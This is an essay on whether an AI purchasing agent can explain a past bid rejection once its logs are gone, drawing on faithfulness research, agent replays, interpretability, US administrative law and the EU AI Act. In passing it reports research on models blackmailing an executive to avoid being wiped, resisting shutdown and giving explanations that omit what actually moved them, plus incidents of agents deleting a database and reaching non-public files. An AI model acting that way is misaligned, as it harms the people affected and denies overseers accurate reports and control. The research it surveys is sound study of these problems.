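Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But a model may answer the same input differently on different occasions, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, as when models still judge a text to be positive or negative after researchers deleted every word that expressed a feeling. A surprising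 answer may therefore be due to the model's instability rather than a false explanation.

These are good objections to tests that rely on one run and one artificial edit, but they have less force against Mayne and colleagues, who used real cases for most tasks, estimated the effect of chance and tried different wordings of the prompt on three datasets. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. If a change of punctuation would have reversed the rejection of B, the decision was unstable, and an agent that says delivery decided it leaves out something important, even if no fairer test could have caught the omission.

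They also argue that models lack access to the processes that produce their outputs. The experiments on cached states suggest that this is too strong, at least while the original text remains in the context. Their proposal to treat a model's explanation as an argument for people to assess is more persuasive. Such an argument may be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model decided. Someone at the company could read the agent's point about the vague clause and agree that B was a poor choice. That would establish a normative reason for the rejection, but the agent's motivating reason would be as uncertain as before.

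### Training models to disclose

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train models to explain themselves more accurately. They illustrate the method with a question about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. At first, a model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stays late", and the answer may change to Jordan wanting to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention the added word if it changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't. During training, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its explanation met this standard.

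Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether the inserted word had changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The word had changed the answer in half of their cases. The correlation was near zero before training, and afterwards it was 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If a model mentions the word half the time, a correlation of 0.54 means it gets about 77 per cent of cases right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

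They also trained models to answer only yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about as well, but when they had to explain their answers in ordinary prose, they still tended to say the word made no difference. So a model can identify an influence on its decision and still leave it out of its explanation. Rewarding the explanation itself corrected this.

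The training did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Llama models trained on single words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no such transfer. For models trained on the hints themselves, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but it gives the same figures for the yes-or-no task, so one pair may be a mistake. Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they determined which words were influential before training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from changes in the models' decisions rather than from better explanations.

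In Cheah's procedure, the model wrote its explanation in a new context that contained only the prompt and the decision, so it could read the decision but had no trace of having made it. The purchasing agent in October is in a similar position, with the bid and the rejection email in front of it. But Cheah's models could see everything that had gone into the decision. The October agent has lost B's delivery history and whatever else it looked up on 3 March, so no training can teach it to mention any influence that information had.

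Ordinary training may also help somewhat. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish versions from intermediate stages of training, and found that the simulatability gain generally rose during the later stages. This result comes from only one family, but it suggests that faithful explanation is at least partly compatible with how developers already train models.

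### The usual reason, for supplier B

Suppose the company tested the agent on comparable bids and found that delivery had decided 16 of 20 rejections. In October, the agent could say with some justification that it probably rejected B over delivery, because that is usually why it rejects such bids. Without other evidence about B, the probability would be about 80 per cent. The agent would be inferring a probable reason from its usual behaviour, not reporting what happened on 3 March. It would give the same explanation for the four bids it rejected for other reasons.

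The line in the memory file may support the explanation less than it seems to. If the agent added "delivery risk" in June, it probably relied on the same sense of what usually matters to it as it did in October, so the note and the October answer would agree whatever happened in March.

The estimate also assumes that B's rejection was ordinary. People often ask about a decision because it seems odd, and a supplier who contests a rejection may have noticed that its delivery terms were no worse than the winner's. The agent's usual reason is therefore less likely to be the right explanation for these decisions than for ones nobody asks about.

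The agent also has to describe the dispositions it had when it made the decision. If the company switched models in July, or told the agent in August to give delivery more weight, the agent may know exactly how it decides in October and still be wrong about how it decided in March. The experienced buyer has the same problem if her priorities have changed since the spring. If she is shown three bids that she accepted in the same week she rejected B, with delivery terms as vague as B's, she should withdraw "It'll have been the delivery terms", because her only evidence for it was her habit.

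## Can the reason be recovered by running the agent again?

A company can sometimes recreate nearly the same conditions in which an agent made a decision, which nobody can do for a human buyer who remembers what has happened since she turned down a bid. The company can give the same model the same text as often as it likes, then change one fact and see whether the decision changes. What it can learn about the decision on 3 March this way depends on whether it still has the text the agent read that morning or has to reconstruct it.

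### Setting up a replay

Suppose first that the company kept everything it needs to run the agent again. This includes the same version of the model, the same settings, such as the temperature, and the exact context from just before the agent rejected supplier B. According to tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, a guide for practitioners, the company has to save exactly what the program sent to the model, including every tool result. A full transcript of the session is not enough, because the software may have shortened or summarised it before the model read it.

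The next step is to return the agent to the point of decision. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that restarts a group of agents from the beginning. It checks that each request the agents make matches the original, then answers it from a recording. At a chosen point, the recording stops and the agents continue live. For the purchasing agent, that point would be just after 9.05, when it had read the bid, the delivery history and the price limit but had not yet decided.

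The company runs the agent from there 100 times, and it rejects B in 80 runs. The company then deletes only the delivery history and runs the agent another 100 times, and it rejects B in 20. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly tests search agents by deleting one document from a list of ten results and replaying from that step. The runs with nothing removed are essential because outcomes also vary by chance. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) call such runs a placebo, repeating the agent's original action through the same procedure and counting only the difference that the change makes. A drop from 80 to 20 is far too large to be chance, so in this context the rejection depended on the delivery history.

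These numbers also bear on the single rejection of 3 March. At most 20 of the 80 runs that rejected B with the history would also have rejected it without the history, so at least 60 needed the history. If the observed rates are accurate, the chance that the agent would have accepted B on 3 March without the history is at least 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. It could be as high as 100 per cent, if none of the 80 runs would have rejected B without the history.

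*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to narrow that range. The software chooses each word by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If it stores those numbers, someone can change the prompt and rerun the model with them to see what the agent would have done on that occasion, rather than in a fresh run. Few companies are likely to have kept the numbers. The answer depends on the sampling method, since another method could give each word the same odds but lead to a different result.

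### The same text, a different answer

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that runs often differ even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most probable word. They ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests the hardware processes together). At one point in an answer, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another set-up, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the two answers diverged from there.

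The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order depends on the hardware and the load. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With a more precise number format, its accuracy did not vary. Customers of a hosted model usually control neither the hardware nor the format. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such variation hardly affects words with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. A borderline bid is therefore probably harder to replay than a hopeless one.

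Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce the failures from 536 failed agent runs, using a temperature of zero. A complete rerun led to the same failure 68 per cent of the time, and a replay from the recorded beginning did so 81 per cent of the time. The failure recurred in all three attempts in only 41 per cent of cases with complete reruns and 52 per cent with replays. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, got exact replays from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed, so a company that runs its own model has a better chance of reproducing a run.

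A single replay therefore proves little. The agent is expected to accept B in 20 runs out of 100, so accepting B on the company's first rerun does not show that the saved context is wrong.

### Rerunning the reasoning

If the company stored the agent's reasoning word for word, it can also restart the agent partway through. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a model could have written many other pieces of reasoning besides the one it did, and that an investigator should compare how the alternatives end. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four open models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and had the model continue 100 times from just before each sentence.

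Models often write a deleted idea again a few lines later, so the researchers kept intervening until it stopped reappearing. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Yet someone who read only one transcript would naturally have concluded that the model blackmailed the executive to save itself.

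Macar and colleagues call this result suggestive, not definitive, because a motive might operate inside a model without depending on the sentences that mention it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gives some support for this caution, since goal conflicts and threats to the AI made unsanctioned behaviour more common in its test environments. A threat could therefore influence what a model does even if the model's sentences about the threat have little effect.

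The researchers also tried to stop the models from blackmailing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern into their reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other pieces of reasoning had almost no effect. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point in a fresh run had a much larger effect, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether. If an investigator writes "B's deliveries are fine" into the purchasing agent's reasoning and the agent still rejects B, the agent may have ignored the sentence because it would never have written it there.

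Another of their experiments is closer to the rejected bid. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. The résumé stayed the same, but the name varied to suggest a different gender or ethnicity, which the model's reasoning almost never mentions in such tasks. Across 500 runs of each version, the name changed how often the model raised particular considerations. Those it raised more often for one group tended to push its decisions towards the known bias. In a statistical analysis, these shifts accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on average, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Similarly, if a manager had left a note in favour of supplier C, comparing many runs with and without the note might show that it made the agent mention B's late deliveries more often, which no single log entry could show.

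Rerunning can also show when a model settles on an action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning contained a stated decision, the choice had nearly always stopped changing before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

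### Changing the situation

An investigator can also test a suspected motive by changing the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looks at a test in which models had resisted being shut down. When the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. The team concluded that the model had been trying to finish what it saw as its main task. This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, but a weak drive that clear instructions could override would have produced the same result.

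*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of questioning for self-driving cars. A language model queries a driving simulator, such as about what would have happened if another vehicle had turned or had not been there, and writes an explanation from the results. In one scenario, a car moves into the left lane. DeepSeek-V3 generated the explanation that the car was avoiding a vehicle merging into its path, and cited two simulations. In one, the car stayed in its lane and had to slow down sharply. In the other, the second vehicle did not merge and the car did not change lanes.

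The researchers tested five language models on ten scenarios, with Claude 3.5 as the judge. The judge's correctness rating, out of 5, rose for every model, from 3.00 to 3.23 for GPT-4.1 and from 3.59 to 4.23 for o4-mini. But the standard errors were about 0.3, and the researchers reported the best-scoring round of each explanation, so the smaller gains are weak evidence. With the simulations, the explanations led the judge to predict the car's goal correctly more often for four of the models, but to predict its next action less accurately for three.

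A driving simulator can restart every vehicle from a known position, but an agent that works in the outside world is harder to rerun because a small change soon leads it somewhere else. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers reran a web-browsing agent after removing its chosen action from the list of options. By the next step, the pages in the original run and the rerun shared only about half their words, and the agent chose the same action in 28 per cent of cases. The purchasing company should therefore change the facts immediately before the decision and look only at that decision.

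### When the company has to guess the context

In October, the company no longer has the agent's context from 3 March. It can write a new one around the bid, but it has to guess whether the agent looked anything up and what it found. Querying the supplier database again does not solve this, since the database may now include B's deliveries from the summer.

Suppose the company writes two versions. In the delivery version, four of B's last twenty orders were late and its price is within the limit. In the price version, B has always delivered on time, so its vague clause is little cause for concern, but its price is over the limit. The agent rejects B in 80 of 100 runs of the delivery version and in 75 of 100 runs of the price version. To see how far the rejection favours one version over the other, the company divides the two rates:

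likelihood ratio = P(rejection given delivery version) ÷ P(rejection given price version) = 0.80 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.07

If the company thought the two versions equally likely before the replay, it should now give the delivery version a probability of 80 ÷ (80 + 75), or about 52 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent it started with. With only 100 runs of each version, the gap between 80 and 75 could easily be chance, but more runs would not help much. If the true rates are 80 and 75 per cent, ten thousand runs would only confirm that their ratio is about 1.07, which is too close to 1 to favour either version by much.

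Removing the late deliveries from the delivery version would still cut the rejections to 20. This shows that late deliveries would have mattered if the agent had read about them, but the company needs to know whether it did. More than one explanation fits the evidence, so philosophers would say that the rejection underdetermines the reason for it.

More specific evidence can distinguish better between the versions. Suppose the rejection email contains the phrase "unable to proceed on the present terms". If the agent rejects B in those words in 30 of 100 runs of the delivery version and 10 of 100 runs of the price version, the ratio is 3 to 1, and the probability of the delivery version rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The company could also count how often the agent writes "delivery risk" in the memory file in each version. But if the agent added those words while tidying the file in June, replaying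 the March decision would be the wrong test for them.

All these calculations assume that one of the two versions is right. The agent may instead have confused B with another supplier, or read a note that nobody now remembers. If a budget rule outside the model overrode its choice, the company could not discover that by rerunning the model alone, however many versions it tried.

### Two reasons, each of them enough

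Even with the original context, removing one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose that on 3 March B was over the price limit and often delivered late. The agent rejects B in 80 of 100 runs with both problems, 79 with only the delivery problem, 78 with only the price problem and 10 with neither. Removing either problem alone makes almost no difference, so an investigator who tested only single removals might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

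Shah deals with combined causes by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. It averages how much each cause adds over every order in which one could introduce the causes:

delivery = ½ × [(79 − 10) + (80 − 78)] = 35.5

price = ½ × [(78 − 10) + (80 − 79)] = 34.5

Together they account for all 70 additional rejections, in nearly equal shares. Shah tested the method on an artificial system that failed only when two steps were both wrong. Assessing the steps one at a time gave each too much blame, while the Shapley method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. He has not validated it on real agents in cases where the causes are known independently.

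Even with an equal split, the agent may have weighed only one of the problems on 3 March. It may have noticed the late deliveries and decided without considering the price. In Davidson's terms, only the late deliveries would then have been its reason. The Shapley value measures how much each problem can affect the decision across many runs, and it would be the same whichever problem the agent acted on that morning.

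### What the agent would do and what moved it

A replay is a new decision, so it is at best evidence about the old one. That evidence is weaker if anything else has changed. If the provider has retired the March model and the company uses its successor, 80 rejections in 100 replays are a fact about the successor. Tools cause a similar problem. Luan and colleagues note that their method is valid only if someone resets or isolates everything outside the agents that affects them, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. A purchasing agent that could send email would have to run against a copy of the system so that the replays didn't send B a hundred more letters.

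A change that reverses a decision may also be unrelated to the agent's reason for it. Canale and Soulis restore a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue. The best of 13 models at choosing such repairs raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo on 62 failed runs. But the researchers point out that an effective repair need not address the earliest cause of the failure. Suppose the purchasing agent rejected B's bid over the price but would have accepted that price with a firm delivery date. If it had emailed B to ask for a firm date, it might have received one and accepted the bid.

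Removing the delivery history raises the same difficulty. The agent might accept B more often because it no longer reads about late deliveries, or because a shorter context makes it less likely to miss a discount on the last page of the bid. Rejections fall from 80 to 20 in either case, but late delivery was the agent's reason only in the first. The company could check by replacing the history with one of the same length that shows on-time deliveries.

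### Looking inside the model

If the original context survives and the company used an open-weight model, researchers can recompute the agent's internal states. They could look for a pattern of activity that represents late deliveries, suppress it and see whether the agent still rejects B. They might also find that the pattern representing the price was barely active when the agent made its decision, which would help identify the reason if either problem alone was enough to reject B.

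Finding such a pattern would not show that the agent acted on it. Okcu and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that read information from a model's internal activity, on the agent in the maze. Before the agent began to reason, the probes identified with 100 per cent accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations left out of their training. Yet the agent still made bad moves, and in three examples it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway. Editing its internal activity while it reasoned gave the researchers only limited control over its moves, whereas giving it reasoning from another decision redirected it. The purchasing agent could likewise have represented B's late deliveries clearly without rejecting B because of them.

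Researchers often test for causes with activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run into another that differs in a single respect. Suitable pairs of runs are hard to produce for agents. For example, in the study of the web-browsing agent, the researchers wanted to know why it sometimes tried to use page elements that did not exist. Removing a valid action it had chosen led to this mistake in only 38 per cent of cases.

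These methods add little if the context is gone, because a model computes its internal states from the text it is given. If the company mentions four late deliveries in a reconstructed context, researchers may well find a strong representation of late deliveries, but only because the company put them there.

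## What should an agent or its operator say when the record is missing?

By 20 October, neither memory nor a replay can establish why the purchasing agent rejected supplier B, but someone at the company still wants an answer. If the agent mentions delivery, it could mean any of three things. "I rejected B because of delivery" is a report of what led to its decision in March. "Given how I decide, delivery is the likely reason" is an inference. "Delivery risk is a good ground for rejecting B" is a present justification and makes no claim about why the agent rejected B in March.

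### What each statement needs

The agent can report its reason only if it has something that survives from the decision, such as a reason it recorded that morning, and some evidence that it acted on that reason. It has neither, so it can report only that its undated note exists.

To make this inference, the agent needs evidence of how it usually decides. It also has to assume that B's bid was ordinary and that its own habits have not changed since March. It should state these assumptions, because the listener may know that one of them is false.

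Anyone with the bid and a standard for judging it can work out the justification in October. It can even rest on facts that nobody could have known in March. If B's warehouse burned down in June, the fire is a good ground for not buying from B now, but it cannot have been the agent's reason. A justification can also be wrong. If the winner's delivery terms were as vague as B's, delivery is a poor ground for having preferred the winner.

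These statements are easy to confuse in conversation. Suppose someone asks "Why did you reject B?" and the agent replies "The bid had no firm delivery date." The reply is literally a true statement about a document, but the listener will take it as the reason for the decision because the question was about a past decision. An agent that answers such a question with a justification therefore has to add that it does not know whether it acted for that reason.

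### An answer about supplier B

Suppose that the company ran its test on comparable bids the week before. The agent could then answer:

> The rejection email shows that we turned B down on 3 March. I can't confirm why, because our log now goes back only to 23 April. My notes include an undated line, "B rejected, delivery risk", but I may have added the reason later. Delivery is still the most likely reason, since it was the reason for 16 of my 20 rejections in last week's test on similar bids. That assumes that B's bid was typical and that I decide now as I did in March. The bid gives no firm delivery date, and I would count that against it today, but I don't know whether I did in March. We still have the bid, so the head of purchasing can review it again if the reason matters.

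The agent can give this answer without remembering anything, and a colleague could check nearly all of it in a few minutes. If the agent saves the answer to its memory file, it should include the date and the word "inferred", so that in a later session it doesn't mistake the answer for confirmation of the first note.

### Is that too hedged?

A buyer who asks a short question and gets a paragraph of qualifications may feel that the agent is trying to avoid blame. Often she doesn't need the qualifications. If she only wants to know whether to invite B to the next tender, she can ask B for a firm delivery date instead of asking the agent about the March decision. If she is just curious, "Probably delivery, but I can't confirm it" is enough.

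The qualification should stay, because people act on the reasons they are given. If the company tells B without qualification that it lost over delivery, B may pay for extra vans and then lose the next tender on price. And if B contests the decision and the company then finds an old backup pointing to a different reason, the company will look dishonest, even if it was only careless.

The complaint does apply to caveats that never vary. If an agent says it can't be certain of its reasons whenever someone asks, even an hour after a decision it has fully logged, its users will learn to skip the caveat, including in October, when it matters.

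### Or should the agent give no reason?

Someone persuaded by the evidence on invented explanations might object that the agent should say only that the record is gone, because people tend to remember the reason and forget the "probably". The colleague who reads the model answer may well write to B that "the agent says it was delivery", and nobody reading that email could tell it began as a guess.

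This is a serious worry, but saying nothing does not prevent the guess. A colleague who hears only that the log has expired will open the bid, see the vague clause and draw the same conclusion, without knowing about the undated note or the test. The company would also lose the justification it can use to decide what to do about B next. Cushman's point that an invented reason can still contain useful information applies here, as long as nobody presents the reason as a report of what happened.

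Sometimes, though, the agent should offer no reason. If it had no note and no one had tested how it decides, "I don't know" would be the accurate answer. It also shouldn't offer a reason in a formal letter to a supplier who is contesting the decision, because the supplier will hold the company to whatever reason the letter gives. The company would do better to look at the bid again and give its reasons for the new decision.

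### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

American administrative law's rule on after-the-fact reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers give up those shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders were to receive stock in the new company. It said it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

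The Court found that the courts had established no such rule. By then the SEC was arguing instead from its long experience of how managers can control a reorganisation. The Court accepted that the SEC had wide powers to protect investors and might have made findings that justified the order. But the SEC had not made them, and the Court judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done" and sent the case back.

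In the Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020), one official defended a decision that another had made, much as the October session has to answer for the session of 3 March. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended DACA, saying it was unlawful. The programme protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. When a court asked for a fuller explanation, Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and gave three reasons for it: the programme was unlawful, its legality was at least doubtful, and there were policy reasons to end it, such as a preference for leaving the matter to Congress.

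The Court refused to consider the second and third reasons, since neither was in Duke's memorandum. It explained that an agency in this position may either explain its original reasons more fully, without adding new ones, or make a new decision for whatever reasons it now has, following the procedure for new decisions. Nielsen had chosen to explain the old decision, so she had to keep to the old reason. The Court set aside Duke's decision, partly because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits and other benefits.

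The Court applied this strictly, holding that doubt about whether a programme is legal is a different ground from its being illegal, although the two are closely related. The government also argued that Duke had been worried about a lawsuit, because the background section of her memorandum mentioned a letter threatening one. The Court replied that her memorandum did not list avoiding a lawsuit as a purpose of the decision. Similarly, the agent had B's price in front of it on 3 March, but that does not make the price a ground for the rejection. If the line in the memory file dated from that day, the agent could expand on "delivery risk" by pointing to the vague clause, but it could not add in October that B had also been expensive.

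The Court reasoned that requiring a new decision lets the people affected respond to the new reasons, and gives the public more confidence that officials did not pick their reasons because they were convenient in court. Without the rule, it said, opponents and judges would have to respond to reasons that keep changing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented on this point. In his view the rule limits what an agency's lawyers may argue, not what its officials may explain. The majority answered that the problem is "the timing, not the speaker". The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, notes that Kavanaugh found Nielsen's explanation reasonable.

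Sending the case back let the managers argue against the grounds on which the SEC was really relying, though a sceptic can say that all this only makes agencies write more. Justice Hugo Black complained in his 1943 dissent that the Court was sending the case back so that the SEC could revise its wording. He was partly right. The SEC recast its rationale and reached the same result, and this time the Court upheld it, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

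### How far the analogy goes

The judges compared Nielsen's memorandum with Duke's and did not try to find out what Duke had been thinking. The rule therefore determines which reasons an institution may rely on, and it would do the same for the purchasing company. If the agent had decided on price but logged "delivery" on 3 March as a rationalisation, the company would be held to "delivery", even though the agent's motivating reason would still be price.

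Courts do not apply the rule to everyone. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that a higher court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if its reasons were wrong. The Supreme Court explained in 1943 that it would be wasteful to send a case back just so the lower court could reach the same result on a better ground. The rule does apply to an agency when the law leaves a judgment to it alone, because a court cannot make that judgment for it.

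Similarly, if company policy excludes every bid without a firm delivery date, B's bid had to be rejected, and a manager can defend the rejection in October whatever the agent's reason was. If the company let the agent weigh price against delivery, the policy does not determine whether the bid should have been rejected. The manager can then say how she would weigh them, but she should present this as a new judgment of her own.

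A private company can also usually turn down a bid without giving a reason, so it would be adopting the rule by choice. It should apply the rule only to what it tells B. A court excludes later reasons in order to hold an agency to account, but an engineer trying to find out why the agent misjudged B should look at everything, including replays and guesses.

### Logs and explanations under the EU's AI Act

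The American rule works only if someone kept the original grounds. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires records of events. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use them. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 does not mention the system's reasons, so a log of queries, results and times might well satisfy it.

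Article 86 lets people ask a deployer for a clear explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A company could describe the system's role without knowing why the system produced its output, but it would find the main elements of the decision harder to explain without the record. Article 86 sets no time limit for asking, so a rejected job applicant could ask in the eighth month about a decision whose log the employer lawfully deleted in the seventh.

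None of these duties was in force for high-risk systems by October 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade association, reports in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into products will apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it seems to be of little practical use before those dates.

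The purchasing agent would probably fall outside these duties even then, because the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, but not choosing a valve supplier.

Even if the six-month minimum applied, it would not have preserved the record of 3 March until someone asked about B. The six months would have ended on 3 September, 47 days before the question came. The company's 180-day limit ended on 30 August, four days short of the minimum, so it would have broken the rule. The requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose might help more, because if suppliers can contest a decision for a year, it is hard to call a log kept for half that time appropriate.

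People also often learn late that an agent did something they need to ask about. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and the agency responsible did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later. Some providers keep their copies for only 30 days.

### Writing the ground down first

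The company could have avoided much of the difficulty by having the agent state its ground for the rejection before it acted. Suppose the tool for sending rejections has a required field for the ground. When the agent calls the tool, the surrounding program records the ground, the time by its own clock, the version of the bid and a list of the documents the agent has opened before it sends the email. If the field is empty, the program refuses the call.

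The entry goes to storage that the agent can add to but can't edit. The program can also include in each entry a short code computed from the entry before it, which makes tampering by anyone else easier to detect. If someone later changes or removes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. Each entry takes up very little space, so the company could keep it for years after deleting the full log. It would need to leave out personal data that it had no grounds to keep.

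With such an entry, the October agent could write: "The ground recorded at 9.06 on 3 March, before the email went out, was that the bid had no firm delivery date." It would be clear that the reason didn't come from a tidying-up in June. If the agent or its manager now brought up the price, anyone could see that this was a new reason. The program could also check some grounds immediately. It could block a rejection that cited the price limit if the price was within it, or one that cited late deliveries if the agent had never looked them up.

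Even then, we could not be certain that the missing delivery date moved the agent. As the experiments with planted hints showed, a model can write down one consideration while another decides the matter, and it can do this as easily before acting as afterwards. A model may also reject a plainly unsuitable bid without any written reasoning, and a required field would then make it give a ground that might have played no part in the decision. An option such as "no single ground" would reduce the pressure to invent one, although an agent could use it to avoid being specific.

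Having to name a ground first may also change what the agent decides. If it can't find a ground for rejecting B's bid, it may accept the bid after all. A company would often welcome that, but the agent might equally come to favour grounds that are easy to state, such as price, over ones that are hard to summarise.

The piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends going further and recording where an agent's important inputs came from, when it retrieved them and whether they influenced a decision. Software can record the source and the time, but finding out whether an input influenced the decision takes experiments on the model. A column headed "influenced decision: yes/no" would probably contain the agent's own opinion, and readers would mistake it for a measurement.

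### Who answers for the rejection

Some people would say that the company shouldn't ask the agent, because its account of itself is too unreliable to use as evidence. They would place responsibility on the people who deployed the agent and the controls they set up. Infosecurity Magazine takes this view on security, arguing that every agent should have a named owner and that a separate policy layer, not the model's reasoning, should decide whether to allow an action and record the reason for the decision. The record would include the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval.

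For B, such a record might show that the agent was allowed to reject bids below €50,000 on its own, that the head of purchasing had approved that limit in January, and that B's bid was for €38,000. All of this could be certain even if the agent's reason was not. The record would also draw attention to things people can change. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not mention in its confession the access token it had used, so a company that studied only the confession might have rewritten the agent's instructions and left the token where it was.

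It also seems right that people should have the duty to answer. A manager chose to let the agent reject bids without review, and someone set the log to expire after 180 days. They can pay compensation, change the limit or lose their jobs, and an apology from the agent doesn't relieve them of that duty. Article 86 likewise gives the affected person a claim against the deployer.

But controls don't explain why B lost, which is what B is asking. It may be true that the agent had authority to reject the bid, but knowing this doesn't help B do better next time. Adding a human signature doesn't help much either if the person signing has sixty bids to approve in an afternoon and sees only the agent's summaries. Her approval would show that she was responsible but little about why B lost.

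So someone needs the authority and the time to reconsider the bid. The head of purchasing can read it in October, compare it with the winning bid and decide whether B should have another chance. If she confirms the rejection because the bid has no firm delivery date, she can defend that reason to B, and she should date the reason October.
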